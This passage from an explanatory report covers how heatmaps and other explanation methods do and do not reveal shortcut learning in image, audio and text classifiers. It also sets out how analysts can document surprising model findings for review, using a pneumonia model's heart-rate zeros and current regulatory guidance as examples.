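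About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better. But in practice, explanations may come from a company that wants its model approved. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examined this risk by adding different amounts of persuasive filler to explanations of a model that predicted who would pass the American bar exam. The filler increased unjustified support for the model, which was discriminatory.

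### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticize the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. Each type of explanation needs its own similarity scale, which makes it impossible to compare heatmaps with concept scores. The scales are also hard to interpret. When Cardozo and colleagues replaced ideal heatmaps with pure noise, the known-shortcut score fell only from 1.00 to 0.97.

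Their alternative is to train a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal model. The planted shortcuts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

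| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps identified faulty networks at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. Learning a shortcut for one class apparently changes how a network processes other classes.

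This is good evidence that explanations contain more information than people can extract from them. It is weaker evidence for what the paper's subtitle suggests, that explanations can detect unknown shortcuts. The second classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled as faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all had the same shortcut as the faulty networks in the test. An auditor with a single suspect model has no such networks. The auditor could train some, but would first have to decide which shortcut to plant.

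### Watermarks that light up regardless

The false alarms in the knee X-rays raise the possibility that heatmaps highlight a tag because it stands out, whether or not the network relies on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

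Networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both tests. A useful heatmap should therefore show the watermark as more important for the first group of networks than for the second.

Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. In all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one. Across five heatmap methods, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether training had linked the watermark to dogs explained only 2 to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without any watermarks.

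Heatmaps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the highlighting, that a network has to account for a watermark to detect the ear underneath it, because these networks could not have learned to do so. If a network had learned this, highlighting the watermark would be accurate even though the network was not using a shortcut.

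A further test suggested that brightness affected the explanations. Clark and colleagues reversed how colours were stored, so that dark pixels had large values and bright pixels had small ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. With Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermarked area now received less importance with the watermark than without it. Another version of LRP and deconvolution still highlighted the watermark, much as a simple edge detector does without access to the network. In a second study, where the lightness of the whole picture was the shortcut, the importance scores from four of the five methods varied with lightness regardless of how the network had been trained.

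The methods included LRP with the same settings that had highlighted the source tag on horse photographs. That earlier finding still stands because cutting out the tag and pasting it in changed the predictions. The new study is limited because it used one network design and the networks relied only partly on the watermark. The researchers also ignored whether importance counted for or against "dog", and a heatmap that kept this distinction might separate the groups better. Even so, a heatmap that highlights a watermark is very weak evidence that the network relies on it.

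### Looking for the shortcut in the training pictures

A heatmap can't highlight something that is absent from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) shows how this can hide a shortcut. Bacha and George added a red square to the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep, but not of cows, and trained a network to tell the two animals apart. The network often classified sheep without a square as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal that the missing square mattered.

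Their method looks for the cause in the training data. For any picture, one can calculate the direction in which training would adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on that picture. Let g be this direction for the misclassified test picture and g′ the direction for a training picture. The two pictures are related if the directions are similar:

S = (g · g′) / (size of g × size of g′)

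If g is (3, 4) and g′ is (4, 3), S is 24/25 = 0.96, so further training on one picture would also help with the other. If g′ is (4, −3) instead, S is 0, and training on one would not help with the other. The method ranks the training pictures by S, then makes a heatmap of a training picture showing how much S would change if each pixel changed slightly. In the example, the most influential pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

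Bacha and George have some evidence that their heatmaps reflect how much the network relies on the bright red square, rather than highlighting it regardless, as happened with the watermarks. When they put the square on a larger share of the sheep, the network became less accurate on sheep without it and the heatmaps gave the square more importance. They also tested the method on ordinary small photographs by keeping only the most important 20% of a training picture's pixels and training the network on the result for one step. This reduced the error on the related test picture, whereas keeping a random 20% increased it. The difference remained statistically significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels.

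For this, the auditor needs access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Someone also has to recognise that a highlighted square is irrelevant to sheep, but that is much easier than imagining the square without having seen it.

### Laughter in recordings of applause

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes automated the step of saying what the highlighted evidence is. They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. For each sound, they made one dataset in which every clip of that sound also contained the same companion sound, such as laughter with applause, and one in which the companion never appeared.

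The system cuts a clip into pieces of a tenth of a second, silences different pieces and measures how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most important 10% of the clip and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining audio. For each audio model, a text model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and proposes five concepts that recur in that class and not in the others. The system keeps a concept if it was proposed from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

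Some classifiers might not have relied on the companion sound, so the researchers tested each one on clips with and without it. The table gives recall, the share of clips identified correctly, averaged over the target sound and all the others.

| Sound and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without it | Shortcut learned? | What the system reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | yes | laughter |
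| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | yes | male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | yes | speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | yes | "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | no | nothing about a clock |

The system clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, too vaguely, but a person who listened to the clips could have identified the continuous sound. With only four shortcuts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

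Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their experiment had little chance of producing one. The companion-free datasets contained no laughter or clocks, so if the researchers explained each classifier with clips from its own dataset, as they seem to have done, the system had no companion sound to identify. The dog classifier is the only one whose dataset included a companion sound that it did not rely on. A stronger test would be to use clips with laughter to explain the applause classifier that was trained without it, as Clark and colleagues did with watermarks.

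The system also reported "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise" for the applause classifier that had no companion sound. "Beep" probably came from music that the system had cut into short pieces, and "explosion" probably came from the audio models misidentifying applause. Crowd noise was common in the clips and might be a real shortcut that nobody planted. The researchers scored only the target and companion sounds, so none of these reports counted as false alarms, but an auditor would have had to investigate all three.

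### Conditions for finding a shortcut

Nearly all the conditions in the wolf-husky experiment favoured finding the shortcut. The snow was visible, the ten photographs included animals with and without it, and nearly half the students suspected it from the start. Explanations failed to expose shortcuts where at least one of these advantages was missing. The blur was hard to see in a heatmap, even for someone looking for it. The red square was absent from the picture that Bacha and George explained with Grad-CAM. Participants who did not know that a dog classifier might be faulty came to doubt it but did not reject it.

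An auditor has the most control over which cases to inspect. The most useful cases contain a suspected cue but belong to a different class from the one the cue is associated with, like the husky in snow. Ravuru and Srivastava select such cases automatically for text. If no cue is suspected, the auditor can at least generate explanations for many varied cases, including the model's mistakes, and trace some of those cases back to the training data.

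Even when all three conditions hold, people can fail, as they did with the captions. The conditions also don't prevent false alarms. When an auditor who suspects tags inspects a picture with a visible tag, a heatmap of a sound model will mislead them.

The spurious score avoids this problem because it needs no explanation, and it worked for both the blur and the tag. An auditor who suspects a cue can calculate the same score. Explanations are most useful before the auditor knows which cue to add.

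## How to record a surprising finding for review

The person who investigates a surprising feature is often not the person who decides whether to use the model. A hospital's safety committee or a bank's validation team may first hear of the finding months later, when the analyst has moved on to other work. A good record has enough detail for them to repeat the analysis and, if they have reason to, disagree with it. They can't do either with only a chart and the sentence "heart rate behaves strangely".

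### What each field is for

The record starts with the exact versions of the model and the data, because either can change while its name stays the same. A hospital that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model would learn little about whether the first relied on doctors' orders. The data version includes any code that prepared the data. In the aeroplane photographs, the software that made the pictures square introduced the shortcut, so the original files alone would not reproduce it.

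The record next gives the expectation, its author, and its date. The date shows that the expectation came before the scores. The analyst should also note how many results they looked at, since one odd graph among ten is a stronger warning than one among five thousand.

The record should give the size of the effect, a measure of uncertainty and the number of cases behind it. "Asthmatics had 20% lower odds of death" is specific enough for a reviewer to check, unlike "asthma looks protective." The record should also claim only what the method can show. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list statements from published papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution.

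The method field records everything a reviewer needs to reproduce the number, including the software, the rule for hiding features, the baseline or background data that replaces them, the number of samples and the random seeds.

The analyst lists each competing explanation for the finding, along with an observation that would count against it. For example, intensive treatment and early visits to the doctor could both explain the asthma finding, and treatment records could help to distinguish them. If the analyst records only their favourite explanation, a reviewer may take it as established.

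The confirming test field records the change the analyst made to the input, the predicted and actual results, and any controls, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays. It also includes failed tests, because otherwise a reviewer might see one success without knowing that five other attempts failed.

The record then includes which people would get a wrong prediction, how many there are, and whether the error makes their risk look too high or too low. The harm depends on how people use the model. The asthma pattern endangers patients if a doctor relies on the model to decide whom to send home, but it is harmless in an insurer's forecast.

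The record ends with the decision, its owner and the events that would reopen it. The decision might be to edit the model, restrict its use, accept the pattern or keep investigating. Without an owner, an open question tends to remain unresolved after the project ends. Events that reopen a decision could include a new purpose for the model, a new hospital, or a change in how staff enter the data.

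### The heart-rate graph

A finding from Caruana and colleagues' 2015 pneumonia model is a good test of these fields. The graph for heart rate showed high risk at 10 to 30 beats per minute and at 125 to 200, but predicted risk did not seem to vary between 40 and 120. The researchers then found in the data that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and that nobody had one between 40 and 120. The records apparently used 0 for any rate in that range because staff considered it normal.

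The table shows how much of the record a reader can complete from the paper.

| Field | What the paper provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An average of 100 fitted models, with 46 single-feature graphs and 10 heat maps; no version number | Partial |
| Data version | 14,199 patients, 9,847 of them for training; nothing on how the heart-rate column was prepared | Partial |
| Expectation | The normal range for adults, but no expectation dated before the graph | Blank |
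| Finding | The share of zeros, the gap from 40 to 120, and the ranges with high risk; the size of the effect only as a small graph | Partial |
| Method | A direct plot of one term, with error bars of one standard deviation across the 100 models | Complete |
| Competing readings | A rate of 0 may mean "normal" or "not measured" | Complete |
| Confirming test | A look at the recorded rates, which confirmed the gap; no test of the predictions | Partial |
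| Who is affected | Nothing | Blank |
| Decision | An open question about what risk the model should predict from 40 to 120 | Blank |
| Owner | Nothing | Blank |
| What would reopen it | Nothing | Blank |

The paper was meant to demonstrate a type of model, so these blanks are not a criticism of it. For the graphs on chronic lung disease and chest pain, the researchers did say what evidence would lead them to edit the model. A hospital that wanted to use the model would need a similar statement for heart rate.

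A reviewer can use the numbers in the paper to narrow down what a heart rate of 0 means. About 9% of the 14,199 patients, or roughly 1,280 people, had a heart rate other than 0, and all of those rates were abnormal. If 0 meant only "not measured", some of these 1,280 would surely have had a normal rate. So 0 must include normal rates, but the reviewer still needs to find out whether it also includes patients whose heart rate nobody took.

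A reviewer could check that in the original charts. Suppose they pull 60 at random from patients with a rate of 0 and find a normal measurement in every one. The share of unmeasured patients among the zeros is then probably below 5%, because if it were 5%, a sample of 60 would include no unmeasured patients less than 5% of the time.

The charts would not show how the model handles a normal heart rate, which matters if a hospital connects it to monitors that send the actual number. The model has never seen a patient with a rate of 80, so its score for 80 depends on where its decision trees happened to split between slow and fast heart rates. To test this, an analyst could take the held-out patients with a rate of 0, change the 0 to 80, leave everything else the same and compare the predictions. If 0 means "normal", the two predictions should be nearly equal. If the change added half a point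 to the score, a patient's predicted risk would rise from 10% to about 15% because of a normal heart rate. The ordinary held-out test can't reveal this, because its data contains the same zeros.

If the charts show that 0 means "normal", the simplest repair is to convert any incoming heart rate from 40 to 120 into 0 before the model runs. The hospital would have to revisit that decision if it retrained the model on data with actual heart rates. The record should also mention respiration rate and blood urea nitrogen, which have the same kind of zeros.

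### Unstated choices that make a finding uncheckable

The method field for heart rate is short because the graph is part of the model. For a post hoc explanation, the analyst makes many more choices. Sarpong and Commey's paper, from July 2026, proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions:

1. the model, its training data and the output under explanation
2. what counts as a feature, and how the display transforms the scores
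3. the baseline or background data
4. the rule for representing an absent feature
5. the path or sampling strategy
6. the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
7. the size of the approximation error, with seeds
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when someone randomises the model
9. a measure of how faithful or stable the explanation is
10. the known weaknesses that apply

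The fourth item can reverse a finding. Income and credit limit, the two rescaled features from the section on credit models, are identical. Suppose the model outputs twice the income and ignores the credit limit. For a customer 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, the output is 3 points above average. The Shapley values depend on what the software substitutes for a feature it treats as unknown.

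| Substitute for an unknown feature | Income | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| A value from a randomly chosen customer | 3 | 0 |
| A value that fits the customer's known features | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under the second rule, knowing the credit limit is as good as knowing the income, so the two features share the contribution. Suppose a record lists "credit limit contributed 1.5 points" but omits the rule. A reviewer who recalculates with the first rule gets 0 and might suspect a mistake or a different model, although both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value without such a rule "underdetermined".

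An unstated baseline causes the same trouble. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The feature accounts for a difference of 0.993 compared with a baseline of 0, but only 0.075 compared with a baseline of 0.5. Someone who measures the slope at x = 1 instead gets 0.034 and might conclude that the feature hardly matters.

A chart can also hide a surprising finding. Many charts show the absolute size of each score but omit its sign, which was the surprising part of the asthma finding in the pneumonia model. In such a chart, asthma would appear as a moderately important feature, which would surprise nobody.

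The checklist's own example shows that even a careful report can leave gaps. It describes Shapley values for a boosted-tree model of credit risk with 14 features, using 1,000 reference cases drawn from the training data. It reports that the calculation is exact, with "no sampling error", but this is true only for those 1,000 cases. A different 1,000 would shift each average by around 3% of the spread between cases. The example also reports a sanity check against "random weights" without explaining how to randomise a model made of decision trees, and it does not identify the training data, although the checklist's first item requires this.

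When a reviewer's result differs from the record, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both analyses explain the same output and define features the same way. The reviewer then compares the baselines and the rules for absent features, and estimates the approximation error in each result. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. Apparent disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

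The checklist is an unofficial proposal and covers only attributions for single predictions. It also leaves out what the analyst expected, other possible explanations, the people affected and the decision. An analyst could complete all ten items for the asthma finding and still not tell a doctor that following the model would mean sending asthmatics home.

### How people explain an unintuitive feature

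Reviewers may supply their own explanation if the record doesn't contain one. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews as if the words revealed the writer's opinion. Participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

Qu and colleagues, of the University of North Carolina, studied words that were predictive, but of the opposite sentiment from the one they seem to express. They trained logistic regressions to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. "Problems" predicted a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative review because customers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

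The researchers then showed such words to 300 people, 50 in each of six groups. One group saw only the word. Each of the other groups saw the word with a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained it, a sample of those reviews, common phrases from the reviews, or the pie chart and one of the other two. Participants judged which opinion the word predicted and whether a model should rely on it. They also described situations in which someone would use the word that way.

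People who saw only the word did no better than guessing at which opinion it predicted. The pie chart alone led to more correct judgments, but it did not significantly help people describe valid situations, and they found it no more helpful or trustworthy than no evidence. Sample reviews alone took longer to use and did not significantly improve judgments. The pie chart with common phrases improved people's judgments, their descriptions, and how helpful and trustworthy they found the evidence.

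In the study, the model was always right to rely on the word, so evidence that made people more accepting also made them more accurate. The results therefore don't show what would help someone reject a shortcut. A pie chart of deaths among asthmatics would be just as persuasive as the one for "problems", but it would lead people to accept a dangerous rule.

The 3,447 situations and reasons that participants wrote down for Qu and colleagues suggest what a reviewer will want to know, although the study didn't collect participants' questions. In 3,030 of them, people gave a concrete example, so a reviewer will probably ask to see actual cases. Another 347 concerned what the word means in this setting, and 56 concerned why anyone would bother to write it. This last kind was rare, but it explains both "fit" and the heart-rate graph, because customers don't report that a part fits and staff apparently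 didn't write down a normal pulse.

A record should include the counts and some cases from each side of the pattern. The cases must come from the same data as the finding, because an explanation that holds in one dataset may not hold in another. For example, the word "minutes" predicted positive reviews of car products, which people installed in five minutes, but negative reviews of pet products, which broke within minutes.

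### What existing documents cover

Developers and regulators already use several kinds of document that could record a surprising finding. The model card is the oldest of those considered here that apply to AI models in general. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short description of a trained model's intended use, performance and limits.

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with SR 26-2. The new letter contains *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

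The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists what the documentation must include. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends what manufacturers should submit to the agency when a medical device uses AI. The draft recommends that a device's labelling describe its known limitations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The draft is marked "Not for implementation", but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next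 year* that the agency has made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027.

None of these documents requires a record of surprising findings as such. The table gives the closest wording in each.

| Document | Binding? | Closest wording | Fields it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | No | "Caveats and Recommendations" (a heading) | Finding, who is affected |
| Bank guidance (Federal Reserve) | No | "supporting the tracking of recommendations, responses, and exceptions" | Decision, follow-up |
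| Annex IV (European Commission) | Yes, once the duties apply | "foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risks to health and safety" | Finding, who is affected |
| FDA draft (Orrick) | No | "known limitations" | Finding |

The bank guidance is somewhat similar. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess a model's design, and notes that managers may question a model's assumptions "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected". But the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that found an odd interaction in its chatbot like the one in the trolley problem would have to rely on its own rules.

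Annex IV has the most specific requirements. As it stood in May 2026, it called for a description of "data cleaning methodologies" and of how the developer obtained the data, where relevant, so the zeros in the heart-rate column would belong there. It also required test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", which would cover a confirming test and identify who was responsible for it. Another clause covers "the relevance of the different parameters", which might mean a ranking of input features, though in machine learning "parameters" usually means the weights a model has learned. Even if the clause does mean a ranking, a company could file one without stating its baseline or its rule for absent features, and a regulator could not check it.

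The word "foreseeable" in Annex IV may also discourage record-keeping. Once an analyst has written that the model underestimates the risk to asthmatics, the company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so a company worried about liability might prefer that the analyst not write it down. A duty to keep a record of what the analyst expected and which checks were completed would weaken this incentive, because a missing record would then be a violation too.

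Under the FDA draft, users of a device would learn about its limitations. But an unresolved finding is not yet a known limitation, so a manufacturer might leave the heart-rate question out of the labelling until someone had looked at the charts. The draft's appendices also include recommended formats for AI model cards, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), so the FDA may bring a voluntary format into official submissions.

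### Which findings to escalate

Writing a full record of every oddity in a large model would take too long. The hospital readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built alongside the pneumonia model has 4,456 terms. At 15 minutes each, examining and recording all of them would take 1,114 hours, or about 28 working weeks. Reviewers who received thousands of records would probably skim them and could miss the few that mattered.

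Recording only oddities in features with high average importance can leave out serious ones. In the heart-rate graph, 91% of patients have the same value, so the feature's average importance may be low even though it matters a great deal to someone with a rate of 150. Caruana and colleagues suggest ranking terms by a combination of measures, including the loss of accuracy when the term is removed, how well it predicts by itself, and its largest contribution for any patient. The last measure would catch a rare but severe effect. It would also pick up noise in sparse data, such as the drop in risk after age 100, so the analyst should note how many patients the effect is based on.

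The bank guidance offers a better way to set a threshold than importance alone. It bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much depends on its output. For a single finding, the equivalent questions are whether the pattern could change a decision about somebody and how bad a wrong decision would be. For heart rate, replacing 0 with 80 in the held-out records would show how many patients cross the hospital's cutoff for admission. That test takes one run of the model, so it makes sense to do it before deciding whether the finding needs a full record.

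Findings below the threshold are still worth a line in a log, with the model version, the date, the feature and what seemed odd. A line takes a minute or two to write, and several minor oddities may have one cause. The zeros in heart rate, respiration rate and blood urea nitrogen might each look too minor to pursue, but together they are a reason to check what 0 means in every column of the dataset. The agencies make a similar point about banks, where several models can fail together because they share data or assumptions.

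A language model could reduce the work of writing expectations for thousands of features. Qu and colleagues asked one whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative in product reviews, and its answers correlated with people's at 0.91. A program could then flag each feature whose learned effect contradicted the expected one. But shoppers' intuitions about words are much easier to imitate than doctors' expectations about lab results, and a language model might have learned the same mistaken pattern as the model under review. An expert should at least check the expectations for features that could affect a patient's treatment.

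Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the findings, because a team near its release date has a reason to raise it. The bank guidance recommends that the people who challenge a model have expertise, independence from its developers and enough standing to get it changed. Such a person could also check the threshold by fully investigating a random sample of the log lines below it. If none of 20 lines proves serious, as many as 14% of the findings below the threshold could still be serious. Checking 60 lines with the same result would lower that limit to about 5%.
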